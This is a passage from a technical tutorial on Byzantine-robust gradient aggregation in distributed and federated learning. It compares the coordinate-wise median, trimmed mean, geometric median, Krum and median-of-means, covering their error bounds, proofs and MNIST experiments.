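These figures describe one coordinate in one round. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) studies how close a whole training run can get to the best model. It assumes that each of n participants holds b samples from the same distribution, and that honest participants compute their gradients over all their samples in every round. The server aggregates the gradients with the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean. If a step takes the model outside a fixed region of allowed parameters, the server moves it to the nearest point inside.

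Let σ² now stand for the variance of the gradient from a single sample. An honest participant averages b such gradients, so the vector it sends has standard deviation σ/√b. For strongly convex error functions, which curve upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola, the final distance from the best parameters is of order

ε/√b + 1/√(nb) + 1/b for the median, and

ε/√b + 1/√(nb) for the trimmed mean,

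leaving out logarithms, the dependence on d and other constants. The ε/√b term is the bias from Byzantine participants, which is proportional both to ε and to the spread of the honest vectors. The 1/√(nb) term is the ordinary error of learning from nb samples, and would remain even if everyone were honest.

Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error. If the task is to estimate the mean of a bell curve and each participant is Byzantine with probability ε, every algorithm will, with constant probability, have an error of order at least ε/√b + √(d/(nb)). So for strongly convex problems, no algorithm can improve how either term depends on ε, n and b. The median's extra 1/b term does not change the order of the error once b is at least as large as n. With 100 participants, 100 samples each and ε = 0.1, all three of the median's terms equal 0.01. With four samples each, the first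 two terms are each 0.05 and the 1/b term is 0.25.

The proof first bounds the error of the aggregated gradient and then follows it through training. If the gradient is never wrong by more than Δ, each step shrinks the distance to the best parameters by a fixed factor and adds an error proportional to Δ. Over many steps, the contribution of the initial distance shrinks toward zero, and the added errors sum to at most a fixed multiple of Δ. The bound has to hold at every point in the allowed region at once, because participants reuse the same samples in every round and the Byzantine ones can influence which points training reaches. Yin and colleagues prove it on a fine grid of points and then extend it to the points between. The gradient bound also gives similar rates for other convex functions and, for smooth non-convex ones, a limit on the smallest gradient reached during training.

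The two rules need different assumptions:

| | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Honest gradients | Bounded variance and skewness | Sub-exponential tails |
| Knowledge of ε | None | An upper bound |

Skewness here means the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Sub-exponential tails fall off at least as fast as an exponential curve. This makes all moments finite and is a much stronger condition than bounded skewness. The trimmed mean itself does not need such thin tails and is also close to optimal for heavy-tailed data. If the server trims more than it needs to, the trimmed share replaces ε in the bound.

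The median theorem also requires that

ε + √(d · log(…)/(n(1 − ε))) + 0.4748 · S/√b < 1/2,

where S is the bound on skewness and the logarithm grows slowly with n and b. When the left side is 1/3, the bound on the gradient's error includes a factor of about 4, and this factor grows without limit as the sum approaches 1/2. The condition is hard to satisfy in practice. The middle term forces n to be several times larger than d, although real models usually have far more parameters than there are participants. For a linear regression example, Yin and colleagues prove that the skewness is at most 480. If it were really that large, each participant would need more than 200,000 samples, but the bound is probably very loose.

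*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that the rates depend heavily on the assumptions about skewness and tails. If the honest gradients have only a bounded covariance, the bias of both coordinate-wise rules can be of order √ε instead of ε, a factor of ten at ε = 0.01. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes the two rules as simple and fast, and says they perform well in low dimension but do not have optimal dependence on d.

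### Where the 1/b term comes from

The server needs to estimate the mean of the honest gradients, but the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. Suppose a single sample's gradient follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a median of 0.69. If each participant averages ten samples before sending, the median of the averages is 0.967, and with 100 samples it is 0.997. With b samples, the median is below the mean by about 1/(3b). Adding participants does not close this gap, because every honest participant's value comes from the same skewed distribution. With ten samples each, even a million honest participants would have a median near 0.967.

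The proof bounds how much skewness and the other two sources of error can each change the fraction of values below a given point. Byzantine participants can change this fraction by at most ε, and random variation among the honest participants changes it by an amount of order 1/√n. The Berry–Esseen theorem, which measures how quickly averages approach a bell curve, limits the effect of skewness to 0.4748 · S/√b. The median therefore lies between two quantiles of a bell curve whose levels differ from one half by at most the sum of these three amounts. Near the centre of the curve, a small change in the fraction corresponds to a proportional number of standard deviations. The standard deviation is σ/√b, so the three amounts contribute errors of order ε/√b, 1/√(nb) and 1/b.

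Yin and colleagues note that earlier analyses of medians of averages could show only that the result was as accurate as one honest participant's value. This error bound is of order 1/√b even when ε = 0, so it does not show that participants gain anything by working together.

The trimmed mean avoids the 1/b term because it starts from the honest average, whose expected value is the true mean. If that average is wrong by at most t, every honest value is within s of the true mean, and the server trims a fraction β from each end, the error is at most

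(t + 3βs)/(1 − 2β).

Here t is of order 1/√(nb). Sub-exponential tails keep s close to 1/√b, up to logarithmic factors, even for the most extreme honest participant. Trimming a skewed distribution introduces bias, but the βs term already covers this bias, which disappears as β goes to zero.

### Tests with false labels

Yin and colleagues tested the rules in 2018 on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. For a logistic regression model, they divided the 60,000 training images at random among 40 machines and made two of the machines Byzantine by replacing every label y with 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. They repeated the test with a convolutional neural network on ten machines, one of them Byzantine, with each machine using a tenth of its data in each round. The table gives the percentage of test images that the final models classified correctly:

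| Model | Mean, no attack | Mean, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ε = 0.05 | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional network, ε = 0.1 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |

In the logistic regression test, both rules recovered at least nine-tenths of the accuracy that the mean lost. In the convolutional test, which used only ten machines, the trimmed mean recovered about four-fifths and the median about three-fifths. The trimmed mean's advantage there is consistent with its lower variance, but the two tests also differed in the model and in ε. Yin and colleagues set the trimmed share to exactly the true value of ε, which a real server would not know. They also did not report results for the median or trimmed mean without an attack, so we can't tell how much of the remaining accuracy loss came from the Byzantine machines and how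 much from the rule itself.

The Byzantine machines computed correct gradients from false labels, and Yin and colleagues stress that the resulting values were moderate. Averaging can therefore lose eleven percentage points of test accuracy to two machines in forty, even when neither sends a value that stands out. This was still data poisoning, and the machines did not choose their vectors to defeat the median. Xie and colleagues, also in 2018, tested extreme values on MNIST by replacing six of 20 gradients with random vectors whose coordinates had a standard deviation of 200. Averaging failed, but the coordinate-wise median converged only slightly more slowly than averaging did without an attack. Large random values are the easiest for a median to resist, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform against a careful adversary.

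Yin and colleagues also tested a version that needs only one round of communication. Each machine trains a complete model on its own data, and the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the models' parameters. They prove that this version achieves the median's three-term rate when the error function is quadratic. In a logistic regression test with ten machines, one of which had random labels, the median reached 89.0% accuracy and the mean reached 83.7%. Without the attack, the mean reached 91.8%.

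Later work suggests that the damage from false labels depends heavily on the set-up. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) made the same label change on one of ten machines. When they distributed the MNIST images at random, the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules for softmax regression, the multi-class form of logistic regression. For a small neural network on MNIST and a convolutional network on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the mean's accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack. Peng and colleagues had each machine send a running average of gradients from single samples, whereas Yin and colleagues' machines sent a fresh gradient from a tenth of their data. Peng and colleagues did not test whether this difference explains why one mislabelled machine in ten lowered the mean's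 accuracy by 17 points in the 2018 convolutional experiment and by so little in theirs.

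## How is a median taken of whole gradient vectors?

The coordinate-wise median can return a vector unlike any of its inputs, such as (0, 0, 0) for the honest vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The result also depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes so that one is perpendicular to the triangle the vectors form, all three vectors have the same coordinate along that axis, so the median moves into the triangle's plane.

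Rules based on distances avoid this problem because rotating the axes does not change the distance between two vectors. The best known of these rules are the geometric median, which can be any point in space, and Krum, which returns one of the received vectors.

### A pull of fixed strength

The geometric median of V₁, …, Vₙ is the point z that minimises

‖z − V₁‖ + ‖z − V₂‖ + … + ‖z − Vₙ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. For single numbers this is the ordinary median, and with squared distances it would be the average.

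We can think of each received vector as pulling z towards itself. If z moves a small step straight towards Vᵢ, the distance to Vᵢ falls by the length of that step, whether Vᵢ is near or far. Every vector therefore pulls with a force of exactly one. With squared distances the pull is proportional to the distance, so a vector a million times further away pulls a million times harder. The geometric median is the point where the unit pulls cancel:

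(V₁ − z)/‖V₁ − z‖ + … + (Vₙ − z)/‖Vₙ − z‖ = 0.

(If the median coincides with one of the received vectors, the pulls of the others need only add up to a vector of length one or less.)

Suppose four honest participants send (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose average is (0, 0), and a Byzantine participant sends (M, 0). The mean of the five is (M/5, 0), which grows without limit as M grows. By symmetry, the geometric median is at some point (x, 0). The two honest vectors on the right pull it towards them with a combined force of 2(1 − x)/√((1 − x)² + 1), and the two on the left pull it back with 2(1 + x)/√((1 + x)² + 1). The Byzantine vector adds a force of 1 to the right. The forces balance at x ≈ 0.62, where 0.70 + 1 = 1.70. None of these forces depends on the size of M, so the geometric median is about (0.62, 0) whether M is one or a billion. The coordinate-wise median of the same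 five vectors is (1, 0) for any M above 1.

A second Byzantine participant at the same distant point moves the median to x ≈ 1.10, and a third moves it to 1.68. With a fourth, half of the eight vectors are Byzantine, and their combined pull is 4. The four honest vectors do not all pull in the same direction, so their combined pull is less than 4, and the median moves all the way to (M, 0).

### How far can a minority move it?

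Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, turned this picture into a lemma that holds in any number of dimensions. Suppose that all but a fraction ε of the vectors lie within a distance r of some point c, with ε below one half. The geometric median then lies within C · r of c, where

C = (1 − ε)/√(1 − 2ε).

The constant is 1.01 when ε is 0.1, 1.34 when it is 0.4 and 3.6 when it is 0.49.

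To prove this, suppose that the median z were further than C · r from c. From z, the direction to each vector near c would differ from the direction to c by an angle whose sine is below 1/C, so each of these vectors would pull z towards c with a force of more than √(1 − 1/C²). For the value of C above, this square root equals ε/(1 − ε). There are at least (1 − ε)n such vectors, so their combined pull towards c would exceed εn. The other vectors number at most εn, so they can pull z away from c with a force of at most εn. The net force would therefore move z towards c, so z could not be the geometric median.

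In the five-vector example, r is √2 and ε is 0.2, so the lemma guarantees that the median is within 1.46 of the honest average. The actual distance is 0.62. Chen and colleagues use a version with a larger constant, 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), but a shorter proof that uses only the triangle inequality. Minsker shows that this larger constant also holds for other ways of measuring distance.

The vectors outside the ball may be Byzantine, or they may come from honest participants who happened to draw unusual examples. The lemma applies to any mix of the two, which makes it useful for noisy gradients, as long as together they make up less than half of all the vectors.

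Minsker also notes that the geometric median always lies in the convex hull of the inputs, so it is a weighted average of them with no negative weights. For the three vectors at the start of this section, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The geometric median is not always better than the coordinate-wise median, however. When Minsker applied both to averages of groups of samples, the geometric median had the smaller error bound only in 165 or more dimensions at a failure probability of 10%, and only in 15,806 or more at 1%. Neural networks usually have far more parameters than either threshold.

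A more serious limitation is that C never falls below 1. Even if only one participant in a thousand is Byzantine, the lemma guarantees only that the median is about as close to c as the honest vectors are, and r may be large for vectors with many coordinates. The lemma doesn't show that combining a thousand gradients is better than using one.

### Computing it by repeated averaging

No general formula gives the geometric median directly, but the balance of forces suggests a way to find it. Rearranging the equation gives

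z = (β₁V₁ + … + βₙVₙ)/(β₁ + … + βₙ), with βᵢ = 1/‖z − Vᵢ‖,

so the median is an average in which each vector's weight is one divided by its distance from the median. The weights depend on the unknown z. Weiszfeld's algorithm therefore starts from a guess, computes the weights, takes the weighted average as the next guess and repeats.

In the five-vector example with M = 100, the calculation starts at the mean, x = 20, and successive passes give 5.92, 1.69, 0.84, 0.69, 0.65 and 0.63. By then the Byzantine vector has about 0.3% of the total weight. If M were a billion, the mean would be at x = 200 million and each early pass would divide x by only about four, so an attacker can slow the calculation by sending an enormous vector. A server can prevent this by starting from the coordinate-wise median instead.

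The algorithm also fails if a guess lands exactly on a received vector, because computing that vector's weight then means dividing by zero. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, replace any distance below a small number ν with ν, and show that this is equivalent to rounding off the sharp tip of the distance function. They prove that the total distance's excess over its minimum shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of passes, down to a remainder of at most ν/2. In their experiments, three to five passes gave a good solution.

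They chose Weiszfeld's algorithm because it works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the average of the participants' updates. The server therefore can't sort the individual vectors or compare their distances, but it can broadcast its current guess of the median. Each device then computes its own weight, and the protocol returns the weighted average. With three passes per round, the geometric median requires three times as much communication as averaging.

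The devices in this system run several steps of local training, then send updated model parameters instead of gradients. The server weights each device by the amount of data it holds, so the corrupted devices must hold less than half of the total weight, however many of them there are. The method does not require an estimate of the level of corruption in advance.

Pillutla and colleagues tested the method in 2019 on handwritten characters from 1,000 writers and on the lines of 628 Shakespearean roles. In the harshest test, corrupted devices chose parameters that reversed the sign of the weighted average. Training with ordinary averaging diverged in nearly all runs, while the geometric median still converged. When the corrupted devices instead trained faithfully on inverted images or reversed text, the geometric median was more accurate for a linear model, but the two methods performed about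 equally well for neural networks. The first test was designed to defeat averaging, so it is little evidence of how the geometric median would perform against an attacker who targets it.

The method does not protect against fully Byzantine participants. It tolerates a corrupted device that sends arbitrary parameters, but only if the device then computes its weights correctly and keeps its parameters unchanged during the passes. Pillutla and colleagues state that every rule built from a fixed number of secure averages needs such an assumption. Each secure average is linear, so one participant who lies during the averaging can set the result to anything.

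Their convergence theorem covers least-squares problems in which all devices draw data from the same distribution. The server samples devices at random in each round and may pick too many corrupted ones, so the theorem also has to allow for this. With a quarter of the devices corrupted and 3.3 million rounds, it requires about 700 devices per round.

### Averaging in groups first

Chen and colleagues' algorithm keeps some of the benefit of averaging. The server divides the n participants into k equal groups before training starts. In each round, each honest participant computes its gradient over all b of its samples. The server averages the vectors within each group, takes the geometric median of the k averages, and uses this median as the gradient.

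With k = 1 this is ordinary averaging, and with k = n it is the geometric median of the individual vectors. Between these extremes, each group average draws on nb/k samples, so the averages of groups without Byzantine members are less scattered than the individual vectors, which makes the radius r in the lemma smaller.

One Byzantine participant can still control the average of its own group, so f of them in different groups can spoil f groups. Most of the k groups must therefore be clean, with some margin for clean groups whose data are unrepresentative by chance. Chen and colleagues require k to be at least 2(1 + c)f for some fixed c > 0, and they choose k close to this minimum because the error grows with k.

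Their theorem assumes that the average error over the whole population is strongly convex, that the gradient noise has sub-exponential tails, and that each group holds somewhat more than d samples. The distance from the best parameters then shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor of order

√(df/(nb)),

when f is at least 1. If nobody is Byzantine, the floor is √(d/(nb)), which is the best possible order without further assumptions about the parameters. In their linear regression example, the theorem guarantees that the distance falls by at least 6.7% per round until it nears the floor, so about log(nb) rounds are enough.

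In terms of the Byzantine fraction ε, the floor is √(dε/b), so adding participants does not lower it if ε stays fixed. The coordinate-wise bounds of Yin and colleagues contain ε where this one contains the larger √ε, but the two analyses make different assumptions and treat d differently. Chen and colleagues suspected that the factor √f might come from their proof or their algorithm rather than from the problem.

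The grouping makes the rule easier to break. With 100 participants in 20 groups of five, ten Byzantine participants control half of the group averages if each is in a different group. Assigning participants to groups at random helps only a little. If 30 of the 100 were Byzantine, a random group of five would have only about a one in six chance of containing none of them. A server designed for 30 Byzantine participants needs more than 60 groups, which leaves fewer than two participants per group on average and almost no benefit from averaging.

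Chen and colleagues show that approximating the geometric median by stopping the calculation early adds an error proportional to the length of the longest group average. A Byzantine participant can make that average as long as it likes, so their server discards group averages longer than a threshold of order d before it computes the median.

### Krum

The geometric median is usually a new point that no participant sent. Blanchard and colleagues instead looked for a rule that selects one trustworthy vector from those received. Choosing the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others is vulnerable to the two-colluder attack described earlier, in which one colluder shifts the average and the other sends the shifted average.

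Adding up plain distances stops that attack. The received vector with the smallest total distance to the others is called the medoid. If all honest vectors lie within r of a point, the medoid lies within (3 − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε) · r of that point, by the same triangle-inequality argument that Chen and colleagues use for the geometric median.

Blanchard and colleagues kept the squares but limited which distances count. They first considered searching all groups of n − f vectors for the most tightly packed one. This is robust, but with 40 participants, ten of them Byzantine, the server would have to examine about 848 million groups. Their rule, Krum, approximates the search by looking only at each vector's nearest neighbours. (They named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.) It works like this:

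1. For each received vector, the server computes the squared distances to the other n − 1 vectors.
2. It adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these to get the vector's score.
3. It returns the vector with the lowest score. If several tie, it takes the one from the participant with the lowest identification number.

In the earlier example of that attack, eight honest participants sent 1 and the Byzantine pair sent −53 and −5. Krum scores each value by the sum of its six smallest squared distances to the others, so the honest values score 0 and the −5 scores 216. The −53 no longer affects any score except its own, so it cannot get the −5 selected.

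The number n − f − 2 comes from the proof. Each vector's score leaves out f + 1 of the n − 1 other vectors. For an honest vector, at least one of those left out must be honest, so any Byzantine vector that counts towards its score is no further away than some honest one. Distances between honest vectors therefore limit every honest score. If Krum selects a Byzantine vector, its score is no higher than any honest score, so it must be close to its own honest neighbours. The proof guarantees at least n − 2f − 2 such neighbours, which is more than zero only if n > 2f + 2.

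Krum can still select a vector that is further out than any honest one. In the five-vector example, n − f − 2 is 2. If the Byzantine participant sends (2.7, 0), its two nearest neighbours are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its score is 7.78. The two honest vectors on the right score 7.89 and the two on the left score 8, so Krum returns the Byzantine vector. The geometric median is still at (0.62, 0), and even the ordinary mean is only at (0.54, 0). Krum rejects the Byzantine vector once its first coordinate, M, exceeds about 2.73, so an attacker does best by staying just below that limit.

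Computing the scores takes time of order n²(d + log n), because the server needs the distance between every pair of vectors. With 100 participants, it must compute 4,950 distances, each over all d coordinates. The running time grows only linearly with d, which was one of the rule's attractions for large models.

### What does Krum guarantee?

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a definition of robustness that later papers used widely. Let g be the true gradient, and let the honest vectors be independent draws from a distribution with mean g. An aggregation rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of at least 0° and below 90°, if two conditions hold whatever the f Byzantine participants send:

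- The expected output E[F] satisfies ⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0, where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product.
- For r = 2, 3 and 4, the expected value of ‖F‖ʳ is at most a fixed combination of the corresponding moments of an honest vector.

Under the first condition, the expected output makes an angle of less than 90° with the true gradient, so the average step leads downhill. The second condition prevents rare, very large outputs from undoing this progress.

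Krum satisfies the definition only if the noise is small beside the gradient. Let σ² here be the variance of each coordinate of an honest vector, so that the vector's typical distance from g is √d · σ. Blanchard and colleagues require

η · √d · σ < ‖g‖, where η² = 2(n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2)),

and the ratio of the left side to the right is sin α. With 20 participants, six of them Byzantine, η is 14.4. The gradient must be more than 14.4 times as long as the typical error of an honest vector. If the noise from a single example is as large as the gradient itself, every participant needs to average over more than 208 examples per round.

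Adding participants makes the condition harder to meet, because η grows in proportion to n for a fixed Byzantine fraction. With 100 participants, 30 of them Byzantine, η is 59. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor would be enough.

The condition must also fail near the end of training unless the noise vanishes, because the gradient shrinks to zero near a minimum. In their convergence theorem, the gradient goes to zero, but the theorem assumes the condition holds at every point. They therefore interpret it as showing that training reaches a region where ‖g‖ is at most η · √d · σ. Inside that region, Byzantine participants can use the noise to steer the result. The theorem also requires suitably decreasing learning rates and an error function that slopes upwards far from the origin.

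### The cost of using a single vector

Krum returns one worker's vector and discards the rest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that it can need up to n times as many steps as averaging when no worker is Byzantine. Multi-Krum reduces this waste by averaging the m vectors with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues originally selected the vectors one at a time and recomputed the scores after each, which multiplied the computation by m. They left open whether the server could safely compute the scores once and take the m lowest. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved in 2019 that this faster version is also (α, f)-Byzantine resilient.

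Krum and Multi-Krum no longer need the two extra participants if the server adds up n − f − 1 distances instead of n − f − 2. Both rules then tolerate any f below n/2, as *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows for Krum and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) shows for Multi-Krum.

The coefficient κ, used earlier for the trimmed mean, allows a comparison with these modified rules. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, derived upper and lower limits on the smallest κ that each rule can achieve. Taking square roots gives the worst-case error in standard deviations of the honest vectors. For 40 participants, two of them Byzantine, it is:

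| Rule | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.24 | – |
| Trimmed mean | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 38 vectors | 0.47 | 1.39 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 2.48 |

So Krum can be wrong by a full standard deviation even when only one participant in twenty is Byzantine, and the trimmed mean has a better guarantee than either Krum or Multi-Krum. But the upper and lower limits for Multi-Krum are far apart, and its true worst case could be close to the trimmed mean's. When f is small compared with n, Multi-Krum's upper limit improves on Krum's only once m exceeds about 17% of n. Bareilles and colleagues cite several experiments in which Multi-Krum was more robust and faster than Krum, which may explain why practitioners prefer it. They leave the exact coefficient of the geometric median as an open problem.

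Both rules need a value for f, the number of malicious participants. In Flower, a software framework for federated learning, the selection function takes this number as an input (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*). If an operator sets f too low, each score includes more distances, and a distant Byzantine vector can again influence the choice.

The table below compares the rules described so far. The second column gives the condition under which Byzantine participants cannot push the output arbitrarily far from the honest vectors. Running times omit constant factors. The rows for Krum and Multi-Krum describe the original score.

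| Rule | Tolerates | Cost per round | Must know a limit on f? | Output is one of the inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | f = 0 | nd | No | No |
| Coordinate-wise median | f < n/2 | nd | No | Not in general |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | f < n/2 | nd | Yes | Not in general |
| Geometric median | f < n/2 | nd per pass | No | Only occasionally |
| Geometric median of k group averages | f < k/2 | nd, plus kd per pass | Yes, to choose k | Not in general |
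| Medoid | f < n/2 | n²d | No | Yes |
| Krum | f < (n − 2)/2 | n²(d + log n) | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-Krum | f < (n − 2)/2 | n²(d + log n) | Yes | Only if m = 1 |

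## What happens when honest gradients are heavy-tailed too?

Median-type defences limit the influence of extreme values, but when honest gradients are heavy-tailed, those values may account for much of the mean of the honest gradients, which the server is meant to estimate. For example, a gradient computed from a rare kind of image may differ sharply from the rest. If the server ignores such gradients in every round, it never trains the model on that kind of image.

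*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives three examples in which a median-type defence spoils training even though no worker is Byzantine.

### Failure without an adversary

In the simplest example, an odd number of honest participants each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, and with 10,001 participants the average is typically within 0.01 of it. The median and Krum's output are each always +1 or −1. Both average to 0 over many rounds, but adding participants doesn't bring either closer to 0 in any single round.

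The median is also easy to push in this example, because no honest values lie near the centre. Suppose ten of 101 participants are Byzantine and always send +1. The majority value, and therefore the median, is then +1 in about 85% of rounds, so the median's long-run average is about 0.7. A trimmed mean that drops ten values from each end has a long-run average of only 0.12.

The second example is an image dataset in which half the images belong to class 1, a quarter to class 2, and so on. Gradients from the same class resemble one another. If each participant uses one image per round, about three-quarters of the gradients come from classes 1 and 2. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum follow those gradients and ignore the other classes.

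The last example has a single peak and a long tail on one side. The honest values have density 3x⁻⁴ for x ≥ 1, which gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75. The probability of exceeding x is x⁻³. This equals one half at x = 2^(1/3), so the median is about 1.26. More participants only bring the sample median closer to 1.26. Trimming causes a smaller bias, which depends on how much the server trims:

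| Rule | Result with very many honest participants |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.50 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 1% from each end | 1.45 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 10% from each end | 1.34 |
| Median | 1.26 |

Suppose a model with one parameter θ is trained on numbers z drawn from this distribution, with error (θ − z)²/2. The gradient is θ − z. Its mean is zero at the best parameter, θ = 1.5, but its median is zero at θ = 1.26, so a server that uses the median moves the model towards 1.26. Karimireddy and colleagues prove more generally that on some simple convex problems with bounded variance, ordinary SGD converges but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum miss the optimum for any number of participants.

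This is compatible with Yin and colleagues' guarantee for the median, which includes a 1/b term that adding participants does not reduce. Their theorem does not cover the density 3x⁻⁴, because its skewness is infinite. Larger samples still help, because the median of any distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean. If each participant averages b samples, the gap between the median and the mean is at most σ/√b, or 0.087 here for b = 100.

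Karimireddy and colleagues tested the imbalanced case in 2021 on the MNIST digits. They made each class half as frequent as the one before, in both the training and the test images, and divided the training images at random among 16 honest participants, each of which used one image per round. The median and geometric median reached only about 75% accuracy, which matches the share of test images in the two most common classes. Krum also learned only those two classes. The trimmed mean and centred clipping, a rule they introduced in the same paper, were not limited to those classes.

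The test is better evidence against the medians than for the alternatives. By default, the paper's trimmed mean drops a share of values equal to the Byzantine fraction, which was zero in this test. If that default applied, the trimmed mean was the same as the average. The default clipping radius of 100 may also have left most gradients unchanged. The test therefore does not show that either rule can guard against Byzantine participants and still let the model learn the rare classes. One image per participant is also an extreme case, and Karimireddy and colleagues say median-type rules may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches.

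### How much should a server discard?

A short calculation shows what the best compromise can achieve. Suppose the server knows the true mean and moves every value further than T from it back to distance T. The Byzantine participants can then shift the average by at most εT. The limit also distorts honest values. An honest value at distance r > T loses r − T, which is less than r²/T. The average of r² is σ², so the honest average changes by at most σ²/T. The total error from these two causes is at most

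εT + σ²/T,

which is smallest at T = σ/√ε, where it equals 2σ√ε. With one Byzantine participant in a hundred, the server should allow values up to 10σ from the mean, and the error is at most 0.2σ.

If the variance of honest gradients is only assumed to be finite, no aggregation rule can guarantee an error smaller than order σ√ε. Suppose 1% of the received values are 10 and the rest are 0. If everyone is honest and the 10s are rare but genuine, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 1. If the 10s are Byzantine, the honest mean is 0. The server receives the same values in both cases, so its estimate must be off by at least 0.05 in one of them. Karimireddy and colleagues use this argument to prove a lower bound for every aggregation rule. Gaussian noise allows a smaller error, of order εσ, because it almost never produces a value ten standard deviations from the mean.

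A real server has neither the true mean nor σ. Median-of-means, trimming and clipping are different ways to approximate the same compromise without them.

### Median-of-means

*ℓ₁-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2018) traces median-of-means to work by Nemirovski and Yudin in 1983. For single numbers, it works like this:

1. The server divides the n values at random into k groups of m = n/k.
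2. It averages the values in each group.
3. It returns the median of the k averages.

Averaging within groups first keeps most of the information in the tail, and taking the median of the group averages then protects against the few groups in which extreme values did not cancel.

The guarantee takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose everyone is honest. Each group average has variance σ²/m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it misses the true mean by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by that much only if at least half of the groups do. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a count of independent events can exceed its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−k/8). If we choose k = 8 ln(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most

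2σ/√m = σ√(32 ln(1/δ)/n).

The median-of-means error bound is only four times the bound for an ordinary average of normally distributed data, but it holds for every distribution with finite variance. With 10,000 values and a failure probability δ of one in a million, the bound is 0.21σ, where σ is the standard deviation. For the same values and δ, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the ordinary average is within 10σ of the true mean.

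De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, extended the analysis to an adversary that inspects the values and replaces a fraction ε of them. Each replaced value can spoil one group, so the server needs more than 2f groups. The groups must then be smaller than 1/(2ε), and the average of a clean group has a standard deviation of at least σ√(2ε). This is where the √ε appears for median-of-means. De Juan and Mazuelas prove that for ε up to 0.4 the error is at most a constant times

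σ(√(ln(2/δ)/n) + √ε),

which is the best possible order. They were not trying to find small constants. For δ = 0.001, the theorem needs at least 761 groups even if nobody is Byzantine, so it does not apply to a system with 40 participants.

Chen and colleagues' rule, which takes the geometric median of group averages, is a version of median-of-means for vectors. In *Loss minimization and parameter estimation with heavy tails*, Hsu and Sabato (2013) generalised median-of-means to any space in which distances are defined. They used it for least-squares regression with heavy-tailed data, where the number of samples it needs grows roughly as d · ln(1/δ).

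### The trimmed mean under both threats

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, proved that a variant of the trimmed mean also achieves the best order of error when heavy tails and corruption occur together. The server splits the values into two halves and uses one half to find the cut-offs that exclude a share p of its values at each end. In the other half, it replaces any value beyond a cut-off with that cut-off, then averages the results. Because of the split, the cut-offs do not depend on the honest values they are used to limit.

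Trimming sets a suitable limit T without an estimate of σ. By Chebyshev's inequality, no more than a share p of honest values can lie further than σ/√p from the mean. If p is a little larger than ε, the cut-offs are therefore at most about σ/√ε away, the value of T that balanced the two errors above. The resulting error is at most a constant times

σ(√ε + √(ln(1/δ)/n)).

When f is smaller than about ln(2/δ), the Byzantine participants do not change the order of this error. To achieve a failure probability of δ with heavy-tailed data, the server already has to limit about ln(2/δ) extreme honest values, and the same cut-offs also limit a few Byzantine ones.

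The theorem's constants are again too large to give a practical guarantee. With 2,000 participants, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the estimator trims 18% from each end, and the theorem bounds its error by 4.2σ. Without an adversary, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error of the ordinary average by 0.71σ. The server must also choose δ in advance and know an upper bound on ε. For d-dimensional vectors, the obvious way to compute the estimator takes time exponential in d.

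Later work relaxed the assumptions. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) analyses the trimmed mean for finite samples, including samples an adversary has altered. *Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) shows that the trimmed mean's error has the best possible order even when the variance is infinite. The table below compares how the error from corruption depends on ε in very large samples. It leaves out constants and the spread of the honest values, and the figures in brackets are for ε = 0.01.

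| Honest values | Median-of-means | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite variance, finite moment of order 1.5 | ε^(1/3) (0.22) | ε^(1/3) (0.22) |
| Finite variance | √ε (0.10) | √ε (0.10) |
| Tails no heavier than a bell curve's | ε^(2/3) (0.046) | ε√ln(1/ε) (0.021) |
| Bell curve | ε (0.010) | ε√ln(1/ε) (0.021) |

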